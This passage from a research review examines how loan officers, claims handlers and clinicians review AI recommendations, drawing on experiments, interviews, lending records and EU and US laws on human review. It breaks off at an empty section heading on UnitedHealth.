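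Afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted inputs had related to past decisions, rather than get a list of inputs. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to display the relevant details prominently, so they would not have to search for them. They missed the feedback on their decisions that they got in their normal work.

### A yes-or-no signal instead of a score

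In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether reviewers do better with less information about a model. The participants were 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that was repaid or denying one that was not. The AI's score came from a model trained on the repayment records of Home Credit, a consumer lender.

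Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly assigned the specialists to one of five screens. One showed no AI signal, and another showed the full score as a percentage. The other three showed only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. A higher score meant that the AI predicted a higher chance of repayment.

Specialists who saw the signal with the 50% threshold did best. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the full score. Specialists did significantly worse with the 30% and 70% thresholds, so the benefit came from where the threshold was set, not just from the simpler screen.

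Hiding the exact score could help because people don't weigh evidence perfectly; someone who did could only benefit from seeing it. Suppose a specialist has a slightly bad feeling about an applicant. She approves the loan if she sees a score of 85%, but denies it if she sees 55%, although that score should have outweighed her feeling. If the screen says only "above 50%", she assumes that the score is somewhere in the middle of the upper half and approves in both cases. Likewise, if the screen says only "below 50%", she no longer approves an applicant with a score of 45% because of a good feeling. The bank hasn't deceived her, because everything on the screen is still true.

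The line belongs at the point where someone who had only the AI's score would switch from denying to approving. Here it was 50%, because the specialists earned the same 10 cents for a correct approval as for a correct denial. For the electrician's bank, which breaks even at a 10% chance of default, it would be a 90% chance of repayment. A bank that shows its loan officers "recommend denial" without a score already does much the same thing, if its threshold matches its costs.

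The result depends heavily on what the specialists knew. Their own judgment of an application did not help to predict repayment beyond what the AI's score already predicted. They saw only a simplified application and could not phone the applicant or ask a colleague in the local branch. In this situation, a screen that discourages overrides will improve accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that such cases are becoming more common as models use more data than any underwriter sees.

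Even the best group, the specialists with the yes-or-no signal, should have overridden the AI less. Their 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists with the full score and an ideal decision-maker, so the whole gap was about 10 points. Since the specialists had nothing to add, the ideal was to follow the AI's score. The best group was therefore still about 6 points less accurate than the AI alone.

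A loan officer who does know something extra about an applicant could make worse decisions with a yes-or-no signal, because it hides how far the applicant is from the threshold. She needs that distance to judge whether what she knows is strong enough to justify an override. The experiment didn't test this or the effect of explanations. A bank could reasonably try the simple signal for routine loans and keep the full score for cases in which its officers talk to the applicant.

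Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on it. Less experienced specialists did worse on their own and gained more from the AI, as did people who thought they had little insight of their own to add. The most experienced loan officers may therefore be the hardest to help, at least when their experience gives them no real advantage over the model.

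Many specialists seemed to want less information. More than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score, and those who chose a yes-or-no signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus per case to get it. Dreyfuss and Hoong's model of the specialists' past decisions also predicts that choosing the threshold separately for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points.

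### Where discretion paid off

The opposite approach is to make overriding easier. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did this in *Machine + Man* with 428 lenders on the credit-scoring platform Credit2B. These lenders were companies that let business customers pay later. The platform's neural network predicted whether a customer would pay on time, and the platform turned that prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

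The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower each recommended limit and invited them to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw the same scores and limits without a slider. Across nearly 500,000 borrowers, lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did.

Lenders with the slider did better overall, as measured by their customers' later payments and credit scores. But credit risk improved only among very opaque borrowers, meaning private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. The model had almost no information about these firms, so human judgment helped. The two groups did equally well with public companies, and even with private firms that used social media.

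Lenders also used the slider to make large adjustments for customers they were competing for, and these adjustments increased credit risk. They weren't necessarily mistakes, because sales to those customers grew more. The model was trained only to predict late payment, while the lenders also cared about winning business. Counting only late payments would have made a deliberate trade-off look like bad judgment.

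The lenders with the slider had no explanation of the score, so the experiment shows when discretion helps but not whether explanations improve it. The lenders without the slider could still ignore the recommended limit, so the experiment probably understates the full effect of discretion. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, though the finding that discretion made no difference for many borrowers does little to promote the new feature.

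Experiments outside lending suggest that people use discretion better when they know which inputs an algorithm uses. The introduction to the special issue describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand for products and sometimes knew something the algorithm didn't. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, so they followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it was worthless. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. For a loan officer, this could be as basic as a line saying that the score doesn't take the applicant's clients into account.

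### How far the results apply to insurance claims

None of these reviewers decided an insurance claim. The fraud analysts' work is the most similar, since some claims handlers also investigate payments that a model has flagged. But the analysts spent about a minute on each payment and mostly looked at data fields, while an investigator can read a repair invoice or ask the customer how the accident happened. If an explanation helps the investigator find the right invoice, it could save her time instead of adding 16 seconds to her review.

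The microloan experiments may be a better guide to medical claims. In them, evaluators with limited information made worse joint decisions with the algorithm when they saw its rationale. A staff doctor who sees only the extracted summary of the hospital letter is closer to their position. Reading the whole letter about the patient with the broken hip gives the doctor rich information, and the doctor might notice that "no complications" in the model's rationale contradicts the second fall on page six. An insurer that wants its explanations to help would then have to make the letter easy to open and give the doctor time to read it.

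The case for a yes-or-no signal is weaker for claims, because it depends on reviewers having nothing to add to the model's prediction, and a doctor who has the letter often does. A yes-or-no signal also doesn't show a claims handler how much to pay or how many days to grant. Setting a credit limit with the slider is more like those decisions, and the slider results suggest that letting handlers change amounts would help most with unusual claims on which the insurer has little data.

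Some claims also involve visual inspection, such as examining photos of a damaged car. The closest experiment is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which 48 Siemens factory workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience inspected products for defects. Those given explanations did better. An inspector can check the AI's answer by looking at the product again, and a claims handler can do the same with a dented door. But a handler deciding whether the dent was there before the accident, like a loan officer, can't check the AI's answer by looking.

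## Interviews, workplace observation and lending records

In an experiment, the researcher decides what the reviewer sees and makes sure it includes an explanation. At work, there may be no explanation or no time to read it, or a colleague may look at the case later anyway. Researchers have studied these conditions by interviewing staff, watching them work and analyzing lenders' records. Interviews can reveal what people believe about a model and what they say they do with it. Records show what people decided and what the decision earned, but not what they read beforehand. Neither interviews nor records can show that an explanation caused a better decision, because nobody randomly assigned the explanations.

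### Claims handlers who believed in keywords

For *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), Benk, Weibel and Ferrario interviewed 14 employees of a Swiss insurance company. Five of them (four claims handlers and a case manager) used software that uses a written description to sort claims into types such as household or car damage. The researchers watched each of the five use it for about 20 minutes by video.

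Four of the five thought the software looked for keywords, but it was a machine learning model that analyzed the whole text. Some had changed how they wrote to suit their theory. One put the keyword first and the description after it, and another said the system got confused "when one writes too much". Others typed in as much as they could, mainly to help the colleagues who would handle the claim next.

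A handler acting on a wrong theory of this kind might shorten "water damage, second burst pipe this year" to "water damage", which leaves the model and the next colleague with less information. Benk and colleagues add that such habits could lower the quality of the data the insurer uses to train later versions of the model.

The researchers showed the five handlers pictures of two possible explanations, one highlighting words in the claim and the other giving a counterfactual. All five said they would appreciate having explanations, but some said they wouldn't have time to use them on every case, one was mostly curious, and another thought they would mainly help new users. The handlers' approval is weak evidence that they would read explanations, because few people in an interview turn down an offer of more information. In Chan's experiment, fewer than half of the participants chose to see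 an explanation that was free.

Highlighting words might even have made the misunderstanding worse because, as Benk and colleagues point out, someone who already believes the model relies on keywords would probably take the highlighting as confirmation. An explanation can be accurate about a single prediction and still give its reader the wrong idea of how the model works.

The handlers were relaxed about errors because they trusted the process more than the software. One said a wrong output was no problem, since the claims managers would adjust it. Another did not trust the AI at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly. Relying on colleagues is sensible if they do check the output, but if the claims manager assumes the handler has already checked it, nobody will. Benk and colleagues asked people about the process but did not measure how many errors the managers caught.

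Five people are too few to show how common any of this is in insurance, but their cases show that people who work with a tool can misunderstand it and adapt their work to the misunderstanding. An experiment with a new interface and written instructions would probably not reveal this.

### Actuaries who put explanations to work

The other nine employees built models. They were six data scientists, a data engineer and two pricing actuaries, who work out what to charge groups of customers. None of them reviewed individual claims, but some made serious use of explanations.

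They first trained a complex model and used SHAP to find inputs that mattered in combination, then added those combinations to a simpler, readable model. To take an invented example, SHAP might show that a young driver with a powerful car is a worse risk than the two facts suggest separately. The actuary can add a term for that pair to the simple pricing formula, which captures some of what the complex model learned.

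This works partly because the actuary can test whether the new term improves predictions on thousands of past policies, and drop it if it doesn't.

*Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (Wu, 2024), a thesis on car insurance pricing, first identifies what actuaries need to know about a model that predicts the number of claims. It then uses a questionnaire to test explanations, particularly ones based on SHAP values. The questionnaire measures two of the three levels of what psychologists call situation awareness, noticing the relevant facts and understanding what they mean, but not the third, predicting what will happen next. This is a better test than asking whether people like a chart, since they may like one that they misread. But it measures how well people understand the model, which may not show how well they would catch its errors.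 In the FCA's experiment, people who knew more about how the algorithm worked caught fewer of its errors.

### Green, yellow and red

Many bank reviewers seem to get a color rather than reasons. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, then interviewed 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others worked for organizations such as debt counselors, a credit bureau and the financial regulator.

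In the process they describe, the bank's system combines its own data on the applicant with an outside credit score and shows the front-desk advisor a traffic light. Green means the advisor should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system can't decide, so the advisor contacts a risk analyst, who reviews the application individually, may consider further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

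A yellow rating means the bank refers the application to an analyst. The bank would refer the electrician's application at a default risk of 10%, just as it does at 14%. The analyst gets no recommendation, so the usual problem of relying too heavily on one can't occur, though the score may still sway her. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of referral for other fields, but they have no figures on whether the analysts' decisions on yellow cases turn out well.

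*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities. At one Dutch bank, mortgage staff saw traffic-light colors produced by a logistic regression with about ten variables. A color alone didn't tell them what to check. The model would have been easy to explain, but the bank deliberately withheld the details so that staff could not game the system.

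The worry is reasonable, because an employee who knows that two years in a job turns yellow into green might be tempted to enter 24 months instead of 23. But secrecy also stops an honest employee from noticing that the system has used the wrong employment date. At another of the banks, interviewees considered the model's developers the most important audience for explanations of a consumer credit model. So when reviewers didn't use explanations at work, at least as of 2021, the reason may have been that nobody gave them any.

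Kuiper and colleagues think explanations would be especially important when a newer model and the bank's traditional rules disagree about an applicant. The reviewer could then ask specifically what the new model has detected that the rules leave out. The interviewees did not yet see this as a concern, because their models were still simple.

In the German interviews, staff who worked closely with the recommendation system called it AI, while managers explained that it followed rules the bank's management had set. Some people involved in lending overestimated what such systems could do. The Swiss claims handlers had made the opposite mistake, taking a machine learning model for a simple keyword search.

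The difference matters when an application is unusual. An advisor who mistakenly thinks the system has learned from thousands of similar families has some reason to defer to it. If she knows that it applies a fixed list of rules, she can ask whether the people who wrote them considered such a family. A short training session could correct the mistake, and may well be more useful than an explanation of each score.

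### Applicants who do not fit the form

A customer advisor told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months and the severance pay would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no current income. In another case, a couple on parental leave wanted a home loan, and the bank processed the application manually because it could not enter their situation accurately in the system.

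Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and think it deserves recognition as a separate role. Beyond correcting wrong answers, the advisor recognizes when the form can't describe the applicant, takes the case out of the automated process, and decides it another way or has a colleague do so. The banks in the study allowed and valued this.

Both advisors spotted the problem because they knew the applicant's circumstances. An explanation such as "No current income" next to the red light would tell an advisor which fact the system had misread, but it is unclear from the interviews whether a list of reasons would have added anything to what these two already knew. People who apply online may have no advisor to tell about their circumstances, and one banking expert complained that the forms have no free-text field.

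The same freedom can hurt applicants. One advisor described a business customer who looked sound until a colleague said the bank avoided that industry because of a past default. A financial researcher recalled a lender that would reject even a consumer loan with good figures if the employee had a bad gut feeling about it. One default is weak evidence about a whole industry, so the advisor's colleague may have been treating an anecdote as soft information.

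These stories show that staff make manual exceptions and how they justify them, but not whether the exceptions improve lending. The researchers had no repayment records to check the stories against, and people are more likely to remember the exceptions that went well. It is also unclear how often staff make exceptions. Züger and colleagues suggest that this depends partly on the employer. Someone whose bonus rises with the volume of loans may take more risks than someone whose manager looks at the accuracy of her forecasts, and someone who fears blame for a single bad loan may prefer to follow the system.

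### Explaining a decision that staff cannot change

In 2019, researchers led by the University of Passau's Anne-Sophie Mayer, Franz Strich and Marina Fiedler interviewed 60 loan consultants who worked with an AI system that made decisions. According to a press release on the science news service idw, the consultants could not change or reject the system's decision but had to justify it plausibly to the customer. In a later field study, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić found that experts who had to explain decisions they could not change developed "explaining practices" to get clients to understand and accept them. They did so partly to rebuild their own authority.

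These consultants aren't reviewers, since they can't override anything, but their situation shows how surveys can mislead. If a bank asks its staff whether they use explanations, many may truthfully say yes because they use them to persuade customers. An explanation used that way only has to sound convincing, and the false reasons that language models gave in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* would often have sounded convincing.

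### Goodwill assessors at BMW

When a car breaks down after the warranty has ended, the manufacturer may still pay part of the repair bill to keep the customer. Dealers request these goodwill payments on the customer's behalf. At BMW, an assessor decides what share of the cost to cover, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The customer has no legal right to the money, but the assessor's work otherwise resembles that of a claims handler who sets payout amounts.

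Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) report in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* that fixed rules could handle about half of 688,879 requests, and people had to assess the rest. BMW developed a model to recommend what percentage to pay on those. The model learned from past decisions, so it predicts roughly what an assessor would have paid. The right payment is unknown because BMW never sees how the customer would have reacted to a different one.

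Staff were reluctant to rely on a model they could not inspect, so Haas and colleagues asked 36 of them, including 16 assessors, what kinds of explanation they would find useful. They typically answered that every kind would be useful. The researchers suspect that many respondents had not understood the differences between the methods, which the survey had described only in text.

The researchers then built explanations from SHAP values and showed them to 23 people, 11 of them assessors, in four formats: two charts and two texts. The most popular format was a text that compared the facts supporting the dealer's request with those against it. About half of all respondents chose it, and the estimate for assessors was about 64% (confidence interval 39% to 90%). The researchers had not expected people to prefer text, because it ranked the reasons without showing how much each one counted.

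Respondents also tended to agree that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. These answers suggest that BMW's staff would accept the system, but they aren't evidence of better decisions, since a merely persuasive explanation would get the same answers. Haas and colleagues warn of overreliance and suggest monitoring for assessors who accept or reject the model's advice too readily.

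Staff helped to refine the explanations and the surveys, which is another reason to treat these answers with caution. The researchers believe that this involvement itself improved attitudes toward the system. BMW also funded the study and employed two of its authors, though it had no role in the design.

The technical tests revealed more about what an assessor would see. The researchers made tiny changes to 100 past requests, such as adding a month to the car's age or 10 to the cost of parts. The recommended payment almost never changed, and the two most important reasons rarely did, but the top five changed in about half the cases. An assessor who compares two nearly identical requests could therefore find different reasons further down the list and look for a meaning that isn't there.

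### What loan officers added at a Chinese lender

Records can cover far more decisions than interviews. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought people back because the AI could no longer charge enough to cover high risks under a cap on interest rates and was turning down too many applicants.

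The AI now processes more than 20,000 variables and produces a report that recommends approving or denying the loan. The report also includes a suggested amount, interest rate and term, even when the AI recommends denial. A loan officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and with the employee who brought in the application, makes the final decision and writes a comment to justify it.

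The researchers analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers were more generous than the AI:

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

In the first version of the study, the AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved. The sample leaves out every application that officers turned down, so the 61% isn't the share of the AI's recommended denials that they overrode. The company says privacy law bars it from keeping rejected applications.

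The researchers compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit under the AI's recommendation. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, found that officers reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount borrowed. In the revised version, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that officers instead added 0.209%, although they still reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

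Most of the reversal probably comes from one changed assumption. The first version credited the AI with the interest rate it had suggested, even for loans it wanted to deny. The revised version assumes that the company would have lent this money to other people at the previous month's average rate, which was lower. Both assumptions are defensible, so whether the average is positive or negative is weak evidence of whether officers are worth having.

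### How much the estimate depends on assumptions

A worked example in the paper shows how much the estimate depends on an assumption about borrowing. The AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan in profit. The researchers assume that under the AI's limit the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 yuan, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan at the AI's rate. They therefore credit the officer with the difference, which is 2.4% of the amount actually drawn.

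But the AI's limit would have covered everything this borrower drew. If she had drawn the same 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have cost the company about 1%.

The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more, almost in proportion, but this would also happen if officers gave higher limits to people who needed more money. When they instead assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount up to the AI's limit, their results about when officers help became much weaker.

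In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College finds a different assumption the most troubling, that each borrower would have been just as likely to default if the AI had set the loan terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because she can't afford the payments, the calculation assigns the same default to the AI's smaller loan and so understates the harm the officer did. Chen and colleagues got broadly similar results when they reran the analysis on loans that had not defaulted, but that analysis can't measure the cost of defaults that officers caused.

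### When the officers did better or worse

Chen and colleagues were more interested in the conditions under which officers helped than in the average. They looked at what officers wrote, whom they lent to and when they decided. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' estimated contribution was in each situation, as a percentage of the amount borrowed:

| Situation | Difference in contribution |
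|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Comment is unusually long | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer decided at one of the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
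| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

On a loan of 160,000 yuan, the family's support is associated with about 740 yuan more profit. These differences are small compared with the variation between loans, and no single factor explains much of that variation.

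The comments are a rare record of soft information. One officer wrote, "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." A model that has data only on whether a lawsuit exists would count it against the borrower, but the officer had learned that he was the one suing. Officers can easily collect such information in conversation, but a lender could also add it as a data field, which would remove this particular advantage over the model.

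The records include only approved loans, so Liu expects the estimated benefits of soft information to be too high. If officers hear about family support from 100 doubtful applicants and approve the 60 most convincing, for example, the data will contain only those 60. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject a loan that the AI would approve. Liu would like to know how often they do, and would worry little if the rate were below 5% but much more if it were 20% or 30%.

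Some of the study's labels are also open to doubt. The first version treats a borrower's other loans as a sign of a complex application, while the revised version treats them as a sign of algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on software even when it does better. The argument is that the AI is especially good at such cases, so officers who depart from its suggestions must distrust it. But these borrowers may be riskier, and an officer who lends them more than the AI suggested will then look worse whatever her attitude to software.

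The researchers also treat it as algorithm aversion when officers ask for a business license or bank statement that the AI has already processed, but a careful reviewer who suspected that the data was wrong would do the same. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the other factors, so there is little reason to discourage officers from checking.

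The sales pressure is easier to interpret. The company showed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen. Officers who were behind contributed less, perhaps because they were rushing to approve loans. In July 2024 the company began to give the default rate of past loans the same weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. In the second half of the year, the gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79, and the loss on borrowers from the officer's home province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31.

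Other problems got worse. The loss from being behind colleagues grew from 0.60 to 0.94. Deciding at the busiest hours made no difference in the first half of the year but was later associated with a loss of 0.60, possibly because officers were trying harder and tired sooner. The company also separated its loan department from its sales department around the same time, so the new evaluation policy may not have caused all of the changes, good or bad.

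None of this measures how officers used the explanations. They received the AI's report, but the records don't show whether they read it or how long they spent on it. A lender could log when officers open an explanation and compare how often they override the AI with and without opening it, though they might open it mainly for cases they already found difficult. Randomly giving the explanation to only some officers, as in the microloan experiments, would solve that problem.

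### Recommended terms and red flags

Loan officers elsewhere have followed the software more closely. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues studied officers who had allowed local borrowers larger loans relative to their collateral than nonlocal borrowers. This gap shrank substantially when officers started from an algorithm's lending decision, which they adjusted only modestly. When officers received just an advisory credit score, the researchers found no reduction in bias. The format of the advice can therefore matter a great deal. A proposed loan amount is harder to ignore than a score that the officer still has to turn into a decision, which helps if the proposal is sound but is dangerous if it isn't.

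*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022), an earlier study of a small business lender, suggests a different role for information on the screen. Liu had all the coded data that the loan officers saw, and could separate the part of their decisions based on it from the part based on soft information. A machine learning model made much better use of the coded data than the officers, who took in only a few of the useful facts and focused on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. But the officers used these as warning signs to decide where to look for soft information.

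An explanation could also help the officer decide what to ask, though SHAP's ranking isn't designed for this. "Short trading history" may top the electrician's list, but asking her about it won't change how long she has been trading. The officer might learn more by asking about an irregular payment further down, which could turn out to be the deposit on her van.

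## What laws, lawsuits and investigations show about human review

Whether a loan officer or claims handler sees an explanation is largely up to her employer. Lawmakers have often required firms to involve a person in a decision or to give the customer reasons. They have rarely required firms to explain the model's output to the reviewer:

| Rule | A person takes part | The customer gets reasons | The reviewer gets an explanation |
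|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | On request, after an automated decision | On request | No |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | On request | On request | No |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Someone must be able to oversee and override the system | On request | In part: that person must be able to interpret the output |
| US credit law | No | Yes | No |
| US state laws on health insurance denials | Yes, before a denial | Yes, under separate claims rules | No |

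### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a general ban, which applies even if the customer never invokes the right. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the customer's explicit consent. Even then, the customer can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

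The case tested a version of the idea that a bank can avoid the ban by having an employee make the final decision. A lender had turned down a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after the German credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

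The judges disagreed and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. Without this ruling, neither company would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

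A bank that doesn't know how the bureau calculated a score can't explain it to the loan officer, so she can depart from the score but has no way to examine it.

Züger and colleagues read the ruling broadly, arguing that a process still counts as automated if a person accepts the system's recommendation "without further regard". They warn that firms may otherwise add an employee just to "rubber stamp" the output, and perhaps to take the blame for it. Their reading is reasonable, but it goes beyond the ruling, which concerned a bureau's score and not a bank employee who confirms her own bank's recommendation. In the German traffic-light system, a red light that advisors nearly always follow would come close to the SCHUFA case, but a yellow light would not, since the analyst decides largely independently.

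The ruling also doesn't specify how much reliance is too much, and counting overrides can't show whether officers relied too heavily on a system. Suppose a bank's system recommends 1,000 denials and its loan officers confirm 980 of them. The officers may have clicked through the list, or read every file and found 20 exceptions. To show that its officers really decide, the bank would need other evidence, such as their notes, the time they spent and whether the 20 borrowers they approved repaid. A quota of overrides would do harm, because overriding a good model at random makes decisions less accurate.

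### Reasons for the customer

A second Court of Justice case dealt with the content of explanations. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had apparently treated her as not creditworthy.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, says a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the firm believes an answer would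 reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country can't let trade secrets override the customer's access in every case.

The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model. A European bank that sent customers false reasons like those the weaker language models produced in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* could have a legal problem as well as a practical one. The ruling gives less guidance on cases where explanations produced in good faith differ, such as when SHAP and LIME rank different inputs first.

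This right is meant to help the customer contest the decision, but more detail about a model doesn't always help. In the FCA's experiment, seeing the algorithm's exact rule made people challenge fewer wrongful denials. An explanation could therefore satisfy the Court's wording and still make a customer less likely to object.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from November 20, 2026, goes further for consumer loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision. The electrician would probably have to rely on the GDPR instead, because she wants the van for her business.

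The AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation for the reviewer. It classifies systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness or are used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not specifically list private insurers' claims decisions. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. A supplier could arguably meet much of this with training and a good manual, without explaining each score. The Act also gives people affected by decisions made with these systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as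 credit scoring.

US credit law takes nearly the opposite approach to Article 22, requiring lenders to give reasons for a denial but not to have a person review the application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, the lender must give the specific main reasons, and telling the applicant that her score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 guidance that this applies even when a lender's model is too complex to explain easily. The duty would remain if the bureau withdrew that guidance, because it comes from the act and the regulation. A US bank can automate a denial from start to finish, as long as the reasons on the notice are specific and accurate.

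### Clinicians and denials of care

US health insurance law has moved toward requiring human review. Four states passed laws in 2025 against using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's law, for example, requires a health care provider to independently review a claim or prior authorization request before the insurer denies it.

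DHInsights, citing KFF, reports that nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. By July, lawmakers in four more states had passed laws or broad restrictions, according to a law firm's analysis described in PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, so adding them could mislead. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets insurers use AI in the decision process, but the AI can't issue a denial until a qualified person has completed a review involving a clinical peer, and it can't overrule that peer's judgment. Georgia doesn't require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they use AI.

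KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) lists other common provisions. Alabama insurers that use AI for prior authorization must base the decision on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, California requires periodic checks of accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the system at any time. None of the provisions KFF lists covers what the clinician should see on screen or how long a review should take. Inspection powers may matter more than the requirement to involve a clinician, because an inspector can ask for records that show how the clinician works.

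These laws would not protect every patient. They mostly cover decisions about medical necessity, the issue in the broken-hip patient's dispute with her insurer. If the insurer decided that her plan excludes the clinic, the rules on AI might not apply. State laws also probably don't apply to health plans that private employers fund themselves, because a federal law, ERISA, generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Most workers with employer insurance are in a self-funded plan. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF notes that no regulation or guidance yet defines what this means when an insurer uses AI.

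Under federal rules, Medicare Advantage insurers may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make a managed care plan's decision to deny a service. In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions.

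The state laws may not last, because the Trump administration has proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection laws in place. It is unclear whether a rule about who may deny a claim would count as an AI law or a consumer protection law. The federal government is also working with technology companies in six states to test AI for some prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare, the part of the program that the government runs itself.

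### A doctor's signature every second

A law that requires a doctor to issue each denial doesn't ensure that the doctor reads the file. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx. Insurers' rapid denials became a public issue largely through news reports. KFF Health News mentions reporting by ProPublica and others on algorithms that led to quick denials, "apparently with little review".

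Patients have since sued, and the case is still pending. Their complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry.

Cigna disputes the criticism. It has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and checks whether common, low-cost procedures were billed with the right codes. It has also said that the check doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

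If Cigna's description is right, some of these denials may well have been correct. A rule that covers a test only for certain diagnoses can give the right answer in far less than a second. But then the decision came from the rule and the doctor only signed it, since nobody can open a patient's file in a second, let alone read an explanation. In the formula for overrides, the doctor overrides almost no recommendations, right or wrong, so the insurer's decisions are only as accurate as the rule.

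Signing denials in batches might satisfy a law that requires only that a clinician issue them, but it would be harder to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of an independent review.

KFF describes a related case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing whether each patient's care was medically necessary. The administrator agreed to a settlement that set up a fund to compensate people whose claims were improperly denied. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI. An insurer can remove human judgment simply by denying claims from a list of billing codes, so a law limited to AI could fail to cover such denials.

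### Who decided at UnitedHealth

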